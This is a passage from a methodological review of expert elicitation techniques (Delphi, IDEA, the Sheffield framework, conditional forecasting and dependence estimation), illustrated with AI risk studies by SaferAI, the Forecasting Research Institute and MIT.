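Asking directly for a correlation has done well in tests, though it sounds like the hardest format. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six formats in two experiments and found direct estimates of the correlation the most accurate. The participants were business students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight or the prices of two stocks. In Werner and colleagues' account of the study, conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and often contradicted one another. The students did worst when they estimated the probability of two things happening together.

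Other researchers distrust direct estimates of correlation and report that even trained statisticians struggle with them. In a study of 14 experts on air pollution in Alabama, the three most accurate experts had estimated correlations directly, but by another measure the experts who gave conditional probabilities did better on average.

Organisers could combine the two formats by asking for a correlation and then showing the expert the conditional probability it implies. An expert who says 0.71 would learn that this implies a 75% chance of the second quantity being above its median when the first is above its own, and could revise her answer if that seems wrong. Any spare money is better spent on more experts, since *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that averaging across experts generally improves correlation estimates much more than averaging across formats.

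Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, warn that people answering conditional questions confuse the probability of X given Y with the probability of Y given X. Suppose 50 of the 100 gangs that use AI succeed, and 200 of the 900 that don't use it succeed. A gang that uses AI has a 50% chance of success, but only 20% of the successful gangs used AI. Asking about numbers of gangs instead of probabilities makes the difference easier to see. People also tend to overestimate a conditional probability when they think one event causes the other, so the facilitator should ask what else could explain the outcome.

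With more than two quantities, the answers also have to be consistent with each other. If the correlation is 0.9 between A and B and also between B and C, then the correlation between A and C can't be lower than 0.62. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45. The 24 risks in the MIT Delphi form 276 pairs.

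### Chains and Bayesian networks

Experts have less to estimate if the analyst asks about dependence only where one thing directly affects another. In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws each event or quantity as a point, with arrows to it from the things that directly influence it. Experts then estimate the probability of each event given the events that directly influence it.

Describing how an event depends on ten possible causes, each present or absent, still takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) conditional probabilities. A shortcut called noisy-OR reduces these to ten. Experts estimate how likely each cause would be to produce the event on its own, and the method assumes that the causes act independently. Werner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned how three causes produced an invented physical effect. Their answers were more accurate with a version of noisy-OR that allowed for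 unlisted causes than when they estimated the conditional probabilities directly.

SaferAI treats a cyberattack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In the larger cybersecurity exercise, Murray and colleagues calculated the chance of success as

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B),

where sᵢ means that step i succeeds and B is the AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard test of its abilities. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one has succeeded. This is enough if an attack ends at its first failure, because success at one step then means that all the earlier steps succeeded too.

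Experts can easily overlook the condition that the earlier steps succeeded, and this can change the estimate a lot. Suppose half the groups are skilled, with a 90% chance of passing each of three steps, and half are unskilled, with a 30% chance. The average chance at the first step is 60%. The groups that pass it are mostly skilled, so the average chance rises to 75% at the second step and, among those that pass again, to 84% at the third. Multiplying the three gives a 38% chance of overall success. An expert who forgot the condition and answered 60% for every step would estimate 22%.

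Conditioning on the benchmark score also accounts for some of the dependence, since a more capable AI system is likely to help with several steps. In addition, each run of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert. If one expert expects AI to help attackers at every step, her high estimates appear together in the same run.

### What SaferAI's chain leaves out

The chain treats every step as either a complete success or a failure, so it can't represent an attacker who steals half the data. It also leaves out actions that help an attack but aren't essential, and routes to success that nobody listed. If attackers repeat a step, experts give one probability for all the attempts together. The model can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not, for example, how likely one step is to succeed given that a later one did.

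Murray and colleagues also leave out the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, as they acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. More criminals would probably attack if success became more likely. Suppose 50 attacks with a 5% success rate and 150 attacks with a 15% success rate are equally likely. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average success rate gives 10 successful attacks, but the true average is 12.5 because the high values occur together.

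Finer steps would not necessarily improve the estimate. Murray and colleagues say that small steps are easier to judge and show where defences would help most. But a detailed model can miss routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate. Experts may also imagine different methods for each step, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen. Organisers could test for this by asking some experts for the overall chance of success and comparing their answers with the combined figure.

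In a September 2026 paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues say that most AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. But they also see a strong case for simple models, because experts would have to estimate the dependencies as well, and the uncertainty in those estimates could outweigh the benefit of including them. They also discuss a Bayesian network that covers both AI capabilities and defences, designed to show whether a cyber threat has crossed a limit that should trigger government action. However, ordinary Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they can't represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

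Workshop participants expected to need several models for each risk. Two models may disagree about total losses but rank countermeasures in the same order. A government could then rely on the ranking to choose between countermeasures, but it couldn't use either total to set a limit on acceptable risk.

### Conditional forecasts about AI

Experts can also forecast an event under different assumptions about AI. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), specialists and generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% assuming that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

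The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 27 of the 46 specialists said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants considered thirteen possible AI capabilities, and the generalists' answers were similar to the specialists'. The median specialist put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

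Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A specialist who stood by her conditional estimate should therefore have raised her overall estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%. She could reasonably have raised it by less if the early result made her think the test was a weaker sign of danger than she had assumed.

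The Forecasting Research Institute uses broader conditions for its LEAP panel, which it surveys in waves on different themes. In the wave on major risks, some questions had no condition, while others assumed either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid.

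### Checking whether the answers fit together

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an expert's overall estimate would have to be

P(catastrophe) = w × P(catastrophe if rapid) + (1 − w) × P(catastrophe if slow),

where w is her probability of rapid progress. For a catastrophe by 2030, LEAP's medians were 0.08% for slow progress and 1% for rapid progress. The experts' overall figure, which the institute published with its AIRO forecasts, was 0.3%. It lies between the other two, as it should, and implies that w is (0.3 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or about 24%. The figures for 2050 are 1%, 5% and 2% overall, which imply 25%.

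These weights are rough, partly because progress could also be moderate. If the risk with moderate progress were 0.3%, an expert could give moderate progress a 50% chance and rapid progress only 12%, and her overall estimate would still be 0.3%.

Medians also don't have to obey the formula, even if every expert does. In this invented example, each expert's overall estimate follows from her other answers:

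| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.11% |
| B | 0.08% | 1% | 10% | 0.17% |
| C | 0.4% | 8% | 50% | 4.2% |
| Median | 0.08% | 1% | 50% | 0.17% |

Applying the formula to the median risks gives a 10% chance of rapid progress, although two of the three experts said 50%. Organisers can avoid this problem by doing the calculation for each expert and then taking the median. The institute did this when it calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century. The median share was 67% after rapid progress and roughly 30% after slow progress. Organisers can also ask each expert how likely the scenarios are and point out any contradiction while she can still correct it.

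### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

LEAP's risk estimates for 2030 are about twelve times higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Some of the extra risk may come from other conditions that could accompany rapid progress, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries. A government that slowed AI down might leave those conditions unchanged, so it wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a twelfth.

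The same caution applies to the safeguards in the biorisk study. Companies and governments that adopted them would probably take other precautions too, and a specialist might have included their benefit in her 0.4%. To isolate the effect of a policy, organisers should describe who introduces it and when, and tell experts to assume everything else is the same up to that date. They should then ask for the risk with and without the policy. Experts may still disagree about what the policy would change afterwards, so they should explain in their rationales how they expect it to work.

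## Running a Delphi study

A Delphi study replaces a meeting with a series of questionnaires and gives the experts anonymous feedback between rounds. This lets them learn from one another without having to publicly abandon a view they have defended aloud.

### How many bombs?

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method for military questions. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an experiment that RAND had run about ten years earlier. Seven experts estimated how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three quarters. They were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

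The experts answered five questionnaires about a week apart. After the first and third, interviewers asked them to explain their reasoning and clear up ambiguities. Mukherjee (2017) reports in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* that the estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last, while the median rose from 200 to 276. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest therefore fell from 100 to about two, though Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, puts the final ratio at about three.

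The experts agreed less than these numbers suggest. They also chose which industries to bomb, and Brown reports that steel was the only industry they all chose. Two experts could therefore both estimate 250 bombs while imagining quite different attacks. Nobody could check the answer, so the experiment showed that the procedure narrows the range of estimates but not that it makes them more accurate.

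### The procedure

Brown describes a version with four rounds, using the example of forecasting the world's population in 2000:

1. Each expert gives an estimate in private and rates her own competence on the question from 1 (highest) to 4.
2. The organisers send everyone the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. The experts reconsider their estimates and give reasons. In the population example, some expected birth control and prosperity to keep the figure low, while others expected better medicine and farming to raise it.
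3. The organisers send the new median and range, with a summary of the arguments for high and low figures. The experts say which arguments they find unconvincing, and why.
4. The organisers summarise these objections, and the experts give their final estimates. The median of these is the group's answer.

Experts may also ask for facts, such as the current birth rate, which the organisers look up and send to the whole panel.

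The organisers need a rule for when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, continue until the panel reaches an agreed level of consensus, or continue until the answers stop changing. Waiting for consensus is the riskiest option, because it puts pressure on anyone who still disagrees. The answers may stop changing while the panel is split into two camps, which is a legitimate result.

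### Variants and design choices

The RAND procedure is now called classical Delphi. In a policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff introduced in 1970, the organisers try to bring out the strongest arguments for competing policies and don't aim for agreement. A real-time Delphi has no rounds. Experts log in to a website whenever they like, see the group's current answers and reasons, and change their own. Brown expected something like this in 1968, when RAND was already running small studies on typewriters linked to a shared computer. A real-time Delphi could save much of the three to four months that a three-round study takes, but the first answers may anchor experts who log in later.

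Panellists' answers converge mostly in the early rounds. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that the largest change usually comes between the first and second rounds. Each further round takes weeks and some panellists drop out, so two or three rounds are usually enough.

Organisers also have to choose whether to send back only numbers or reasons as well. An expert who learns only that the median is 30 days can't tell whether her colleagues know something she doesn't. Reasons help her judge that, but they take longer to write and read. In an experiment by Gene Rowe and George Wright, people changed their forecasts less often when they saw reasons than when they saw only statistics, but the changes they made after seeing reasons tended to be improvements.

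### When agreement is only conformity

Suppose five experts estimate how many days a company will take to notice an intrusion. After each round, they see the median, and each of them moves halfway towards it:

| Round | Estimates (days) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 200 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 20, 25, 30, 35, 115 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 25, 27.5, 30, 32.5, 72.5 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 27.5, 28.75, 30, 31.25, 51.25 | 30 | 33.75 |

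The range has shrunk to an eighth of its original width, although nobody has learned anything about intrusions. The median is as accurate as it was in the first round. The mean has almost halved because the expert who said 200 lowered her estimate toward the others', and she may have been the only one who knew that skilled intruders can stay hidden for months.

Moving towards the median in this way can't change the median, so conformity doesn't fully explain why the median rose by more than a third in the RAND experiment.

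Some versions of the procedure encourage conformity. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes asking only the experts outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider their answers. A busy expert can avoid the extra work by moving inside the range. Organisers can remove this incentive by asking everyone for reasons.

A panel can also seem to converge because dissenters stop replying. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of panellists who finished with those of panellists who dropped out.

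### How accurate are Delphi groups?

In a 1964 experiment that Brown describes, RAND tested the method on almanac questions, whose answers the organisers could look up. One group of RAND staff answered the questions four times, with feedback between rounds, and a control group answered them twice without feedback. Feedback produced closer agreement, but the answers of the group that received it were no more accurate than the control group's second answers. The control group's answers also converged, simply because its members reconsidered them. Comparing only a panel's first and last rounds therefore overstates the effect of feedback.

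Other early tests were more favourable. Robert Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. In each of two seminars, he randomly assigned half the students to talk freely and the other half to answer four Delphi questionnaires over six weeks. The Delphi groups were more accurate, though there were only two groups of each kind. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports a larger series of experiments with students. Face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates worse more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually improved them.

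In 1999, Rowe and Wright reviewed the published comparisons of Delphi with other methods. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate judgments in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured methods.

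A count of this kind gives a narrow win in a small study the same weight as a large win. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, and they had much the same information. Specialists from different fields have more to teach one another, so they might gain more from the exchange.

In a later experiment, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong assigned 227 people to Delphi groups, face-to-face meetings, another structured kind of meeting, or prediction markets, and asked them ten factual questions. Overall, the four methods didn't differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi beat a simple average of separate estimates. It matched the face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, so its advantage over a well-run meeting seems modest.

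Revision moves the panel's median towards the truth if the experts who were furthest from it change their answers and the best-informed keep theirs. Researchers have found some evidence of this pattern, but an expert may also keep her answer out of stubbornness. Rowe, Wright and a colleague found in 2005 that a majority pulled the minority towards its answer even when the majority was wrong. Organisers who include calibration questions in every round can check whether their panel is moving in the right direction.

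### Sackman's critique

A harsh critique of the method also came from RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. He published the critique as a book in 1975.

Sackman complained that organisers chose "experts" without clear criteria, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgments on complex issues. He thought the apparent consensus came from group pressure, and he noted that laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable from experts'. He also questioned publishing only the interquartile range, which hides the most extreme opinions. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until researchers had shown experimentally that it worked.

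Two replies appeared in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but objected to condemning the method for the way people had used it. Joseph Coates argued that Delphi's value lay in making people think harder about complex problems for which no good model existed, and that nobody should expect highly reliable data from it.

Coates's defence works for a brainstorming exercise but not for a study whose probabilities will go into a risk model. Goldschmidt's is stronger, because better question writing and recruitment would resolve several of Sackman's complaints. Sackman himself wrote that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he didn't systematically compare Delphi with other methods. The comparisons that Rowe and Wright later reviewed address part of his challenge, but they provide no evidence that Delphi panels can predict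 events decades away.

### Rating AI on tests of human skills

In 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer each question on its test of adult literacy and numeracy. It repeated the exercise in 2021 with a procedure close to Delphi, in which experts rated the questions online, discussed the group's results and could then change their ratings. They judged that AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions, up from about 55% in 2016.

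The experts disagreed more about numeracy. Some assumed a separate system for each type of question, while others assumed one system that could handle them all. More rounds would not have settled this unless the organisers had said which they meant.

Researchers can now give such written questions directly to a language model, so they no longer need experts to guess the score. In 2025 the OECD introduced its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine scales, including language, vision and social interaction. The ratings draw on published test results. Experts interpret those results and use their own judgment where good tests don't exist.

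### The MIT Delphi

The MIT Delphi, run with the University of Queensland, took place online in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three.

Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, the anonymous comments and an AI-generated summary of them. The supplement shows the summary for the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, followed by the 12 comments behind it. Some experts replied to each other. One thought that colleagues were treating users as innocent victims of toxic content when users often provoke it. Another asked whether the panel should count all the harm from a biased system or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The second comment exposed a flaw in the question, and finding such flaws is one of the main benefits of collecting reasons.

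The experts rated severity in two scenarios: "business as usual", with no new safeguards against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective ones. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
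| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | At least 5% |

The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the panel's answers and recording how much the average varied. The intervals show how much the result might have differed with another set of similar experts, but they don't account for the chance that such experts are wrong as a group. The first four intervals overlap so much that the order of those risks is uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so another panel might not have put exactly 18 risks at 10% or more.

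Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. It fell most for risks where it had started high. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, or that high figures may just have more room to fall.

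All 272 experts could also choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but only 20th by severity. The two rankings may differ partly because a different group rated the severity of each risk.

### What counted as consensus

The researchers applied a consensus rule only to the ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. At least 90% of the answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match the median exactly. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.

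The panel considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Part of this gap comes from the consensus rule. A median of 5 always meets the rule's 50% condition, because more than half the panel must have chosen 5, whereas the median can be 3 even if only one panelist chose 3.

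Consensus also means different things for the two ratings. Better evidence could settle who is exposed to a risk, but Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about who is responsible is largely about values. Even if all the experts agreed on who is responsible, their agreement would not establish a fact.

### How to read the MIT figures

The paper's main text reports one set of results and doesn't compare the rounds, so readers can't tell from it whether the feedback changed the experts' minds. The supplement labels its example of severity feedback as third-round, so the panel may have had only one chance to revise those estimates. The form also came pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, so an expert who kept an answer may have been unpersuaded or just busy. The researchers have put their data online, but a table of first-round and final answers would have helped readers judge how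 far the answers converged. In 1974, Sackman raised the question of publishing first-round results.

Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise what the panel believes and are not calibrated estimates of how often such events happen. They use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the 10% figure more weight. It presents the 18 risks as its first takeaway and states that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A regulator could reasonably investigate these risks because of the panel's answers, but would need evidence that the panel's probabilities are accurate before checking them against a legal limit on risk.

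The panel disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe, and an average hides this disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel gave a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and the rest gave it 87.5%, the mean would be 21.5%, a figure that none of them believed. Organisers should publish the spread of individual answers beside the mean and ask the experts with the lowest and highest estimates what evidence would change their minds.

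## Running a discussion: the IDEA protocol and the Sheffield framework

In a Delphi study, experts never speak to one another. An expert who has misread a question may not find out, and a specialist who knows something important can explain it only in a comment box. The IDEA protocol and the Sheffield framework (SHELF) let experts talk, but only after each has written down a private estimate. In IDEA, the experts then answer again in private and an analyst averages their answers, whereas in SHELF they have to agree on a single distribution.

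### How IDEA works

An IDEA exercise follows the four steps in its name:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a private estimate, usually in the four-step format. She may consult documents and outside colleagues, but not the rest of the panel.
2. The organisers send everyone a chart of the estimates under code names, along with the reasons for them. The experts then discuss the question in person or online. A facilitator asks people with very high or low estimates to explain their reasoning, and presses the group to consider evidence against its first impressions.
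3. Each expert gives a second private estimate. Nobody has to agree with anyone else.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates with a formula.

In 2016, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol with questions about the Great Barrier Reef. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes how 76 people predicted measurements that monitoring programmes would soon make. One question was how many coral-eating starfish an observer towed behind a boat would see in two minutes at a particular reef. The organisers randomly divided the participants into eight groups, which discussed the questions by email for ten days. The elicitation took five weeks and needed only a conference call, email and PDF forms.

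The discussion uncovered some simple mistakes. One participant had entered 60 starfish and corrected this to 0.6 once the discussion began (the true figure was 0.14). Another had misremembered where the reef was.

Analysts can combine experts' ranges by averaging the limits or by averaging the whole distributions. Hemming and colleagues averaged the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. Suppose one expert's 80% range for the time a company takes to notice an intrusion is 10 to 20 days, and another's is 50 to 60. Averaging the limits gives 30 to 40 days, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the whole distributions gives roughly 10 to 60 days, which is less precise but reflects the disagreement. SaferAI averaged whole distributions in its ransomware study.

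### Does the discussion improve the estimates?

On the reef, 58 people completed both rounds, and the organisers could check 13 of the 14 questions. Most people who revised their answers did better afterwards:

| What changed between rounds | Better | Worse | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the 44 people who changed a best guess | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Calibration of the 45 people who changed a range | 25 | 8 | 12 |
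| Accuracy of the eight groups | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Calibration of the eight groups | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The gains were small. The median group's 80% ranges contained the true answer on nine of the 13 questions before the discussion and on ten afterwards. The ranges stayed about as wide, so the groups didn't improve their calibration just by giving wider ranges.

When people changed a best guess, they typically moved closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time, but changes in a group's average were improvements only about half the time. Some of the largest individual improvements came from people who had misunderstood a question. Discussion may therefore be better at removing large errors than at refining sensible estimates.

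Participants showed little sign of conformity. The typical participant changed only three best guesses and seven ranges. But the test had no control group that answered twice without discussion. RAND's almanac experiment had shown that people's answers converge when they merely reconsider them, so some of the improvement on the reef questions may have come from reconsidering. Organisers could test this by having half the groups answer twice without discussion.

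The protocol had a larger test in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe how 150 people used IDEA over four years, in groups of about ten, to estimate the probabilities of events such as Turkey releasing the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most participants who answered at least four questions were more accurate and better calibrated after the discussion. IDEA also did well against a simple average of separate forecasts and against a prediction market, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Forecasters may have seen fresh news before their second estimates, which would have helped them even without a discussion.

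One objection to letting experts talk is that their errors become more alike, which makes averaging less useful. If discussion among six experts raises the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.5, the average becomes more accurate only if each expert's typical error falls by more than about 15%, according to the formula given earlier. Hanea and colleagues argue that the benefits of sharing information and clearing up misunderstandings generally justify any extra correlation. This is plausible when the question is badly worded, but less so when the experts have all read the same evidence and understood the question.

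### Predicting which findings replicate

The repliCATS project used an online version of IDEA to judge published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. Participants read a paper and estimated the probability that repeating the study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. They then saw one another's estimates and reasons, discussed them and answered again. The project assessed 3,000 findings in 18 months, far more than anyone could have afforded to test by repeating the studies.

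*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* credits the protocol with accurate predictions of which findings will replicate, and recommends that journals review papers in a similar way. The main evidence comes from *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, in which five groups of five people judged 25 findings that other researchers had already tried to repeat, and classified 84% correctly. Because the study covered only 25 findings, the success rate on similar ones could plausibly be from 64% to 95%.

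Marcoci and colleagues got less encouraging results in a later test, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), which compared participants' judgments with 29 new replications. Experienced participants classified 61% of the findings correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Papers written in a hurry about a new disease may be unusually hard to judge, but they are also a closer match to AI questions, where experts must assess recent and often unreviewed work.

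### How the Sheffield framework works

A Sheffield exercise also starts with private work, after the organisers send the experts a dossier of the relevant evidence. *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention* describes an exercise on how much an autism patient's score on a symptom scale must change to count as a real response to treatment. Few studies existed, so the dossier was short. The experts also took a refresher course on the scale and rated two clinical cases so that the organisers could check that everyone was using the scale the same way.

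At the workshop, each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median and quartiles. An analyst fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. The experts explain why their curves differ and discuss the evidence. They then choose a median and quartiles together, and the analyst fits a new curve. The facilitator points out what the new curve implies, such as a 5% chance that a company takes more than 120 days to notice an intrusion, and the group adjusts the curve until they accept what it implies.

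The group's curve is meant to describe the beliefs of a "rational impartial observer". *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* reports that a facilitator asked seven experts advising the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to judge what such an observer would believe after seeing the evidence, the list of uncertainties and everyone's private judgments, and after hearing the discussion. The facilitator told them that the answer should not be an average or a compromise.

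In the Delphi example, five experts thought that a company would need 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200 days to notice an intrusion. If the fifth explains that skilled intruders can hide for months, and the others reply that few intruders are that skilled, an observer who found both points convincing might settle on a median of 30 days, with a 10% chance of more than 150. The mean of the five estimates, 60 days, doesn't reflect either argument, and a majority vote would have left out what the fifth expert knew.

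O'Hagan also uses the imaginary observer to answer his own question about whose belief a combined distribution represents. An expert can accept the group's distribution without giving up her own opinion, because she is only agreeing that a reasonable outsider could hold that view. However, nobody can check what the observer would believe, and experts who disagree about the evidence may disagree about that too.

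### The facilitator and the dominant expert

A Sheffield facilitator needs to draw out every argument without adding their own opinions. Technical knowledge helps the facilitator follow the arguments but makes it harder to stay neutral. In *Pain score distribution*, an elbow surgeon trained in the method interviewed experts about two elbow operations. The surgeon showed the experts the curves fitted to their answers but did not invite them to make revisions, which lost much of the benefit of showing the curves.

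A facilitator can also influence the result by suggesting a curve when the group cannot agree. *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides* describes a panel that was still divided after several rounds. Three experts had each proposed a new curve, and a fourth preferred a curve from the previous round. The facilitator drew a fifth curve, whose tails lay between those of the other four. Such a suggestion can help a divided group agree, but it comes close to the compromise that experts using the method are meant to avoid.

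Dominance is a greater danger in the Sheffield framework than in IDEA because the experts have to settle on a curve in front of one another. The private curves offer some protection, since the facilitator can see when the group is drifting away from a quiet member's estimate and ask why he had a different view. But the experts don't make a second private estimate, so organisers can't tell whether someone has been persuaded or has given up arguing. They could ask each expert in confidence at the end whether a rational observer could hold the agreed distribution, and report how many said no.

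EFSA recommends a group of no more than six to eight experts, since a larger one would struggle to agree and some members would hardly speak.

Not every study that uses the SHELF name follows this procedure. *Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network* describes using SHELF to produce a weighted average of experts' distributions and lists the impartial observer as a member of the project team. Readers should check whether the experts in a "SHELF" study agreed on a distribution.

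There is little evidence on how accurate Sheffield distributions are. Most exercises concern quantities that nobody will measure soon, and each workshop produces only a few distributions to score. Suppose researchers gave each panel 20 test questions to detect panels whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 65% of the time. If they flagged any panel whose ranges contained the truth on 15 or fewer questions, they would catch about 88% of these overconfident panels and wrongly flag about 4% of well-calibrated ones. At four questions a day, each panel would need a full working week for the test, and researchers would have to test many panels to judge the method itself.

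### Two discussions of the same AI question

SaferAI has used IDEA in both of its studies with human experts. For the malware question, Murray and colleagues invited twenty specialists to a two-hour online workshop in early 2025. Eleven accepted, nine attended and two of those left after an hour. The organisers ran two groups and put people from the same organisation in different groups.

By the last two hacking exercises, only five experts' estimates remained:

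| Hardest exercise the model can solve | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of five | A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Fourth of five | B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Fifth of five | A | 65%, 70%, 75% | 70%, 70%, 75% |
| Fifth of five | B | 37%, 38% | 38%, 38% |

In the fourth exercise, discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. In the fifth, the five final estimates averaged 58%, and no expert's own estimate was within ten percentage points of that average.

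Each group had settled on a different argument, and neither heard the other's. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises are isolated puzzles, that real operations are messier, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well.

By the fourth exercise, the experts' first estimates were private but not independent, because each group had already held three discussions. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether an exercise resembled a real network and less about whether it was hard. The organisers could have swapped some members between groups halfway through, or shown each group the other's reasons before the final estimates. If the gap between the groups had remained, they would have known it was a real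 disagreement about the evidence.

The workshop also revealed flaws in the question. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve an exercise reliably or had solved it only once. Murray and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define the hardest solvable task as one that the model solves more than nine times out of ten. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

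### Fifty estimates per round

For the ransomware study, which SaferAI published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues asked much more of their nine experts. They wanted up to 50 estimates in each round, covering five levels of AI capability, with written reasons for each. The experts worked in their own time and met online only for the discussion. The malware workshop's pace was 15 minutes for each estimate and its revision, which the researchers had considered too quick. At that pace, 50 estimates would take twelve and a half hours.

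The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. An expert has some reason to be less sure of her estimate when equally well-informed colleagues disagree with her. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of her ranges and the distance of her best guesses from the group's mean. The correlations averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, which is a strong one.

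A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert is overconfident. She may know something the others don't, and the whole group may be far from the truth. A high correlation can also be misleading. Estimates of losses in dollars have wider ranges and larger disagreements than estimates of probabilities. Unless the analyst first puts the answers on a common scale, mixing the two can produce a positive correlation even for an expert who ignores everyone else.

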